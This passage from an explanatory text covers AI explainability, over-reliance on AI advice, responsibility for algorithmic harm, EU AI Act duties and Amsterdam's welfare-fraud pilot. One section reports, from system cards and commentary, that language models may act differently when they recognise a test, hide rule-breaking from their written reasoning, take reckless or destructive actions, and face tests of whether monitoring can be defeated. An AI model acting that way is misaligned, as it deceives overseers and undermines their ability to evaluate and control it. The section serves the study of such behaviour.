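| Staff will notice if it stops working | Regular checks of its errors | A shift in what the model relies on may give early warning |

Saliency maps that showed nothing suspicious in the second row would be weak evidence, because Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations can miss a shortcut that nobody suspects. The edited images are better evidence. If the hospital later bought new scanners, it would have to revisit every row. After an accident, investigators could also use an explanation of the particular prediction to look for the cause, which they could not do with an average accuracy figure.

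### Looking inside language models before release

Trials are harder to design for language models because people use them for so many different tasks. Laboratories run many separate tests and publish the results in a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) includes tests of the model's capacity for sabotage and of its evaluation awareness, which is its ability to recognise that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness matters because a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test could behave differently in use.

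A model's written reasoning cannot settle this, because models often leave out what influenced them. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview assesses the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, describes how Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. Much as Lindsey and colleagues had done, researchers broke down the activity about two-thirds of the way through the model into features, which they labelled with terms such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". They then used derivatives to estimate which features had affected the model's behaviour.

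*Section 4a*, a summary from the same website, reports that features related to rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and internal analysis indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. It also did not always verbalize its awareness of being tested, so the company introduced more detailed measurements of that awareness.

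This is useful because a model that represents a rule incorrectly and one that represents it correctly but breaks it anyway probably need different corrections. But a label such as "concealment" is a researcher's interpretation, and the same feature might be active when a model processes text about concealment. Altering the feature and checking whether the behaviour changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California, would be stronger evidence. Looking for labelled features can also miss a danger that nobody has labelled, a weakness Adebayo and colleagues found in concept activation.

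Time also limited the assessment. Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to test Mythos Preview before making it widely available to its own staff as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. About a dozen teams ran tests in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use, as Anthropic acknowledges. Long tasks on networked computers had been hard to test in so short a time. The institute concludes that evaluation before deployment is necessary but cannot be the main means of control.

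The Alignment Risk Update of April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) combines several types of evidence into something close to a safety case. It describes specific ways the model could cause harm, then considers how people use the model, experience with earlier models and possible sources of misalignment. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its attempts to defeat the monitoring system had covered only one key component.

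## Whether explanations help people catch AI errors

Many organisations justify using an AI system on the grounds that a person checks its output, such as a radiologist who reads the X-ray or a loan officer who reviews Ana's score. This check makes the system safer only if the person notices when it is wrong. In the experiments on biased advice, explanations alone did little to help people correct the bias, but discrimination is only one kind of error.

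### Why average accuracy can hide over-reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. They measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept.

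Suppose the lender's officers review 100 recommendations, 80 of which are right:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Correct decisions | 78 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Explanations raise the officers' accuracy by two percentage points, but they also raise over-reliance from 50% to 80%. The increased over-reliance would matter most if the system got worse. If only half of its recommendations were right and the officers behaved the same way, they would be correct 67.5% of the time without explanations and 57.5% with them.

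In general, if a share a of the advice is right, people follow a share r of the right advice and correct a share c of the wrong advice, then

Accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × c

A person reviewing an AI system's answers improves on the system only if she corrects more errors than she introduces by rejecting right answers. This gets harder as systems improve. If a system is right 95% of the time and the reviewer rejects 5% of its right answers, she must correct more than 95% of its errors to be more accurate than the system alone.

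To test whether explanations help people catch AI errors, an experiment must include wrong advice and report the results for it separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the advice was correct, so it could not have detected over-reliance.

### The experiments that lowered expectations

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these studies, the AI alone did better than people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them follow it more often improves their accuracy, even if they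 follow it blindly.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short argument for the AI's answer for the logic questions.

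Explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of three tasks, which involved beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights explaining the answer were right 88% of the time. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear on book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes.

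In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in the medical journal JAMA that tested clinicians. As The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73% of the time without AI. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased ones, and about half of them also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Their accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

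| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The researchers expected clinicians to realise that something was wrong, but many did not. The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm. They also did not worsen the clinicians' over-reliance, whereas explanations had done so for some of Bansal and colleagues' participants. The clinicians took part in an online survey and might have been more careful with real patients, though they would also have had less time.

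### Meta-analyses and recent trials

Later evidence suggests that explanations have a small average effect. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People who got AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no advice by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who got the advice alone by only 0.09. If the standard deviation of people's scores is 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 is less than one point. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. No type of explanation was reliably better than the others. Haag measured accuracy, so explanations could change how people respond to right and wrong advice more than the small average suggests.

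Medical studies show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, though this further gain could be due to chance. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed several possible influences and found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' existing attitudes to it had the most consistent effects.

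Language models can now write explanations that are much easier to read than a chart of SHAP values. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three of the four groups also read its explanations, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they read neutral explanations than when they read none, and much of the increase came from following wrong predictions.

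Other results are more encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%. If people were right 70% of the time without explanations, this would raise their accuracy to 73%. The explanations did not measurably reduce how often people corrected wrong advice. However, the 16% estimate is only just statistically significant, and the true effect could be close to zero.

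The best results come from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They compared LSAT questions with visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. The AI was right on six of every ten questions:

| Task and what people saw with the AI's answer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
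| Puzzles, language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the LSAT, language-model explanations helped people accept the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. People who read them were more accurate than the AI alone but still failed to correct more than half of its errors. On the puzzles, people who read the same kind of explanation corrected errors at the lowest rate.

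Each group had only 20 people, and on the puzzles the differences between forms of support were not statistically significant. The puzzle explanations and probabilities also came from different models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot. The difference in LSAT accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but researchers should repeat the experiment with more people before an organisation relies on the result.

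### Why people accept wrong advice

One proposed reason is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. The court-ruling experiment, in which explanations raised confidence in unfavourable rulings, fits this idea. So does *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026), in which 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations directly reduced how often consulting the AI did harm, but they also encouraged over-reliance by making people trust the AI's competence more and feel that it was responsible for the decision.

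Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right, and accept the answer when checking takes too much effort. Explaining a book review may not help, because reading and judging the explanation takes about as much effort as reading the review. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

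They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI's suggestion was right 80% of the time. In the explanation condition, the software highlighted the suggested path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The results mostly fit the theory:

- On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced it.
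- Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow than a highlighted path. People who read them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who got no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

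The second result also counts against the idea that people take any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. If they did, the written directions should have increased over-reliance.

A maze is an unusually favourable case for explanations, because a path through a wall proves the answer wrong. Ana's SHAP values show the loan officer how the formula reached her score, but the officer cannot use them to check whether Ana would repay. The values would still make some errors obvious. If a clerk had entered Ana's income as 3,000 instead of 3, her attribution for income would be 29,965 points, and the officer could see the mistake almost without checking the file.

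The effort of checking may also explain why language-model explanations helped more on the LSAT than on the puzzles. A reader can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. Checking is also harder under time pressure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that clinicians sometimes over-relied on AI when they were short of time or found its explanations very reassuring.

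Fluency is a third possible cause, since a well-written argument can sound right even when it is wrong. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then answered again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a text or a heatmap. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

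*AI Knows Best?* (2025) likewise found that written reasoning increased over-reliance on AI in tutoring decisions, while highlighted text had no notable effect. Experienced tutors over-relied less than people recruited online in most conditions, but not when the AI gave only written reasoning. But in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people followed extremely persuasive explanations less often than neutral ones, perhaps because the exaggeration made them suspicious.

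### Designs that make people check

Some designs force people to think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by making them give their own answer first or wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance. But participants also rejected more of the correct advice, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A lender that chose the design its loan officers preferred could therefore end up with one that they perform worse with.

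Cohen and colleagues' three-step experiment suggests why asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer has mixed effects. For each extra point of initial confidence, the odds that a person would switch to a conflicting AI answer fell by 42%. Confidence therefore helps people keep correct answers when the AI is wrong, but it also makes them more likely to keep their own mistakes. Participants knew that the AI was usually about 76% accurate, yet their own accuracy was only 49.8% after they saw its answers. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment can't show how much that step contributed to this under-reliance.

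Using a display of the AI's uncertainty takes people less effort than using an explanation. Bansal and colleagues found that a confidence score alone worked as well as one with an explanation. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, people who saw the probability of each option corrected the most errors and found the display clearer than the explanations. On the LSAT, though, probabilities did not improve accuracy. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which language models' expressions of uncertainty reduced reliance. Reduced reliance is an improvement only if the advice people stop following is mostly wrong.

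An AI's uncertainty can also determine whether the AI or a person makes the decision. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top two probabilities were far apart and the person's answer had been used otherwise, compared with 60.5% when people made every decision. They applied this rule to existing answers, so it still needs a test with new participants. The rule would also remove human review from the cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

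Showing people evidence for and against an answer makes them more cautious. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people estimated how likely an answer was before and after working with a language model. Those who saw only the model's guess moved far enough towards it that somebody who began undecided would end up 83% sure it was right. For those who also read arguments for both possible answers, the figure was 74%. The people who read the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, but there was no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

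Bansal and colleagues had already tried highlighting the evidence for both answers, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. The second version made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Fewer participants found explanations of both answers useful. By contrast, when a person chose the highlights for the second version, participants judging beer reviews did not make significantly better decisions than those who saw only the AI's confidence, but more of them found its help useful (70% compared with 57%).

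Many of these designs also take time to use. Marusich and colleagues cite tests by Bo and colleagues in which a permanent warning that a language model may be wrong tended to improve appropriate reliance. Other measures reduced over-reliance but made decisions slower.

One explanation design may not suit everyone. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking but increased it among people who do. An explanation could therefore help half of a lender's loan officers and mislead the rest, leaving average over-reliance unchanged.

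### Can human oversight make a flawed system look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Many policies allow an agency to use a risky algorithm as long as a person can overrule it. If people are bad at recognising the algorithm's errors, this requirement provides false security. The agency can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise justify, and can blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong.

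In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians reviewed every prediction, but the biased models still made them less accurate than they had been alone. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* notes that current policies rely heavily on collaboration between people and AI as a safeguard, although research has not yet clearly established which conditions make it work. Responsibility can also fall on people whom the rules barely mention. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care. The clinician is responsible for the decision, but the AI Act mainly regulates providers and deployers, apart from requiring that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

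But oversight sometimes works, and Green's argument would go too far if it implied otherwise. In the LSAT experiment, people who read language-model explanations corrected nearly half of the AI's errors, and the maze studies suggest that people can avoid almost all of an AI's errors when checking is easy. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* even found that the AI's explanation sometimes led people to the right answer when both they and the AI had been wrong.

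An organisation should test its overseers before it relies on them. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recommended evaluating people and the machine together rather than separately. Green largely agrees, since he wants agencies to provide evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

The lender could run such a test with 100 past customers who repaid their loans. It would put their original applications among the officers' ordinary files, each with a false score below 30, and make sure that no letters went out to these customers. If the officers approved 60 of the applications, the lender could estimate that officers catch between 50% and 70% of wrongful refusals of this kind. It would also need files with correct scores, to measure how often officers overrule good advice. It could include explanations in randomly chosen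 files to learn whether they help its own staff. The lender should decide in advance what result would be good enough, because otherwise almost any result could be used to defend the system.

Such a test covers only the errors someone thought to include. The lender would also have to repeat it, because officers may become less careful after months without an obvious mistake. The test also doesn't address Green's objection when the rule itself is at fault. Officers could catch every incorrect score and still refuse people unfairly, because the correct scores favor applicants who have spent years at one address.

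## What designers and deployers are responsible for

If loan officers catch every incorrect score and the lender still refuses people unfairly, someone other than the officers is responsible for the scoring formula. The software firm chose the weights, the lender chose to buy the formula, and an officer signed Ana's letter, so each could blame the others.

### Responsibility gaps

In 2004, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody may deserve the blame for some of the harm that learning machines do. His argument is roughly this:

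1. People are responsible for something only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. The operating manual of an ordinary machine gives its operator this control by describing how the machine will behave. The operator answers for what the machine does when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A learning machine can change its own rules as it operates, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular case.
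4. Therefore, neither of them is responsible for that case, and nor is anyone else.

In one of his examples, a lift system that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might have proved that the system would eventually minimise waiting times, but it could not have predicted this delay.

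The usual reply is that designers are responsible for choices whose consequences they can foresee, even if they cannot foresee a particular output. In the earlier example, the lender refused 18 of the 142 applicants who would have repaid. Nobody could have predicted which 18, but somebody set the pass mark at 30, knowing that any pass mark would exclude some good applicants. Statistics of this kind do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors, which is why Matthias dismisses them. But they indicate how much harm to expect, and that is enough to make releasing the system a choice that somebody has to defend.

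Matthias's own examples support this reply. In one, the developers of software for diagnosing lung cancer accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias thinks the programmer did the best he could. If so, the programmer has a good defence, but patients can still expect him to give it. Matthias also concedes in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly disclosing their dangers.

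The gap is narrower for systems like the lender's, which do not change between updates. It remains for harms nobody could have foreseen, and blame is hard to assign when many people each contributed a little. But someone can owe an explanation or compensation without deserving blame, so organisations can deal with much of the remaining gap by deciding in advance who will answer for what.

### When the overseer takes the blame

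After an accident, people often put too much blame on one person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of an important water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. Newspapers mostly reported the accident as human error.

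In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been looking at her phone, so she may have deserved some blame, but she had not decided how the car would brake.

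Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because nobody has to intend it. The system's design puts one person closest to the failure while others control most of what leads to it. Elish studies public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and her few famous accidents can't establish how common the pattern is. But a loan officer with two minutes per file and no power to change the formula would be in much the same position, especially since experiments show that people often miss an AI system's errors. The lender can fairly blame the officer for missing an error only if it gave her the information, time and authority to correct it.

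### Who owes what

The EU's AI Act divides many of these duties between providers and deployers. Suppose the firm's software learned the formula's weights from data, so that the Act covers the formula as a high-risk system. The table lists the main duties in the order they arise. Those without an article number are good practice rather than specific duties under the Act.

| Step | The software firm (provider) | The lender (deployer) |
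|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to use AI | State what the system is for (Art. 13) | Compare it with the alternatives |
| Choosing a model and fairness measure | Examine the data for bias (Art. 10) and test the system (Art. 9) | Approve the fairness measure |
| Documentation | Write technical documentation (Art. 11) | Record its own choices |
| Impact assessment | Manage foreseeable risks (Art. 9) | Assess the impact on people's rights (Art. 27) |
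| Instructions for use | Write them (Art. 13) | Follow them (Art. 26) |
| Human oversight | Make it possible (Art. 14) | Assign competent people with authority (Art. 26) |
| Logging | Build in automatic logs (Art. 12) | Keep logs for at least six months (Art. 26) |
| Monitoring | Collect evidence of performance in use (Art. 72) | Watch for risks and report them (Art. 26) |
| Complaints | Investigate reported faults | Review disputed decisions and explain them (Art. 86) |
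| Withdrawal | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a faulty system (Art. 20) | Suspend use (Art. 26) |

The most important decision is whether to use AI at all. The Act bans some practices but mostly leaves this decision to the organisation. The GDPR goes further by requiring a data protection impact assessment for risky processing, and the assessment must consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. An organisation should also ask whether it is solving the right problem. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts suggests that preventing fraud might be better than using algorithms to detect it.

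The software firm can build a formula that equalises approval rates or error rates, but usually not both. If the lender never asks which measure the firm used, it in effect lets the firm decide how to distribute wrongful refusals among applicants.

The technical documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to check this. Smaller firms may use a simplified form. Because the documentation is for authorities, the lender may never see it, and Ana almost certainly won't.

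Article 27 requires an impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before using the system, they must describe:

- how and how often they will use it
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how people will oversee it
- what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints

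The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessment and requires the AI Office to provide a questionnaire to help them. This will save work, but a deployer could complete the questionnaire without seriously considering whether to stop the deployment.

The instructions for use are the modern version of Matthias's operating manual and should state how accurate the system is, for which groups, and when it is likely to fail. If the firm never tested the formula on self-employed applicants and leaves this out of the instructions, it shifts the risk of blame to the lender without giving the lender control.

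Deployers must ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove any of this. It recommends specifying who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what should make her intervene and whom she should alert, and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Training alone is also weak evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the amended AI Act no longer requires organisations to ensure that staff understand AI sufficiently, only to support them in developing that understanding.

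Keeping logs for six months may not be enough. Borrowers can default years after a decision, and the Uber drivers' cases concerned events that began eight years before the fine. The lender should keep what it needs to reconstruct a decision for as long as someone could contest it. Because the logs contain personal data, the lender should also strictly limit access to them.

Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think using it as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This is easier if they have set a limit beforehand. If the lender had decided to suspend the formula whenever a reliable sample showed an approval ratio below 0.8, the formula's ratio of 0.72 would already have led to its suspension. Banks need particular care because the Act treats them as meeting its monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules of financial services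 law, which were not written mainly to detect discrimination.

Ana could complain to the lender and, under Article 85, to the authority that supervises AI systems. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online guide, puts the maximum fine for breaking most of these duties at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### When the duties begin

Most of the duties in the table are not yet in force, because the 2026 amendment postponed them:

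| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Bans on most prohibited practices, the duty to support staff's understanding of AI, and permission to process sensitive data for bias testing |
| 2 December 2027 | Provider and deployer duties for uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices (Annex I) |
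| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Ana's lender would therefore have to comply by December 2027, and a hospital whose X-ray model counts as a medical device would probably have to comply by August 2028, unless the exemption for older, unchanged systems applies.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment only bought time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but people who want stricter rules could also complain that the amendment only bought time. Guidance may also arrive late. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need it. The lender can start earlier, and the formula can harm applicants just as much before the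 deadline as after it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of this years before the Act required it. The city disclosed several versions of its model to MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes their investigation.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. A scandal over childcare benefits became public that year. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The city wanted to do better. Its investigators could demand welfare applicants' bank records and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. With Smart Check, the city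 hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases, and save 2.4 million euros a year.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, so staff could see exactly how each input affected the score. It had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

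The city also had to choose a fairness measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which sets out the investigation's methods, gives these results for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
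| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This aim is reasonable, but the measure ignores how many applicants in each group did not need investigating. The figures imply that this was 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure to 13.7% too, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. These percentages also depend on staff judgements about who needed investigating, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

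Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates, objected. In response, the city used fewer inputs and left out age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

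The city went ahead, first running the model on applications from the previous year and having experts check the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. To correct the model, developers reweighted the training data so that applications from people with non-Western nationalities counted for less among those worth investigating and for more among the rest. This largely removed the gap between nationalities, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

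Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the correction might hide unfairness towards smaller groups, such as migrant women. He also thought it wrong in principle to judge people by data on past behaviour.

In 2023 the city tested the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was set too low. More than half the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold could have fixed the overflagging, but nobody had a similarly simple explanation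 for the reversed bias.

Project staff wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

Making the model interpretable did not make it fair or accurate. Staff could explain every score, but they found both biases by comparing errors between groups. A curve for assets shows how assets affect a score, but not which flagged people have done nothing wrong. The correction worked on the old applications and failed on new ones, which is a strong reason to test a system again in real use.

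Stopping was probably the right decision, because the city could no longer show that the system was better than its staff. But it returned to caseworkers who, by its own measurements, were also biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. The pilot's results also do not settle the Participation Council's objection, because even a perfectly balanced model would have left open whether the city should profile everyone who applies for welfare. That was arguably a question for elected representatives from the start, but the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

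### Duties without access to evidence

Amsterdam built its own model, so the city could test and change it. An organisation that buys a system may lack the evidence it needs to meet its legal duties. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) finds that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not best placed to identify risks. The committee wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it, and calls for an AI bill and a new regulator.

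This is a good principle, but it does not always point to the developer. A large bank may have more power than the small firm that supplies its software, and only the bank can see how its officers use the scores. Applied to Ana's lender, the principle gives different answers for different faults:

| Fault | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The firm did not disclose that it had never tested the formula on self-employed people | The firm |
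| The firm disclosed this, but the lender scored self-employed people anyway | The lender |
| A clerk entered an income of 3,000 instead of 3 | The lender, and the firm if its software accepts impossible incomes |
| An officer with enough time and authority ignored an obvious error | The officer, in part |
| The formula puts people born abroad at a disadvantage | Both, because the firm chose the inputs and the lender can measure the gap |

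EU law gives some organisations a right to evidence. If the lender substantially modified the formula, it would become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the software firm would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and allow access for testing. (A firm that has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one is exempt.) A lender that uses the formula unchanged has no equivalent right under that article and depends mainly on the instructions, so it should use its contract to obtain:

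- error rates for groups like its own applicants
- permission to submit altered cases and keep the results
- notice before the firm changes the formula
- the version and records needed to reconstruct a past decision

A firm may refuse because of trade secrets or because its test data are private. One compromise is the arrangement used in the Amsterdam investigation, where journalists designed tests, the city ran them on applicants' records, and the journalists received only the totals. This protected the applicants, though the journalists had to trust the city's figures. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce the results, partly because it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. A firm should therefore save the data split and the exact model version along with its results.

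If the firm refuses even this, the lender can choose another product. A lender that buys a system it cannot test is responsible for that choice, whatever the contract says about liability.

### Settling conflicts between values

Even with good evidence, a deployer may have to choose between accuracy, fairness and privacy. It could settle such conflicts as follows:

1. Turn the conflict into a choice between specific options, and measure how each would affect each group.
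2. Discard options that are unlawful, or that are worse than another option in some way and better in none.
3. Consult the people who would bear the costs, and answer their objections.
4. Give most weight to harms that are severe, hard to reverse and hard for people to avoid.
5. Have someone with authority over the system make the decision and say what evidence would change it.

Suppose the lender tests three versions of its formula on the 200 applicants from the earlier example, half of them born abroad:

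| Option | Good applicants refused, born abroad | Good applicants refused, others | Loans not repaid | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the formula | 14 | 4 | 31 | None |
| Drop years at address | 9 | 12 | 35 | None |
| Replace it with a record of rent payments | 6 | 8 | 29 | A year of bank statements |

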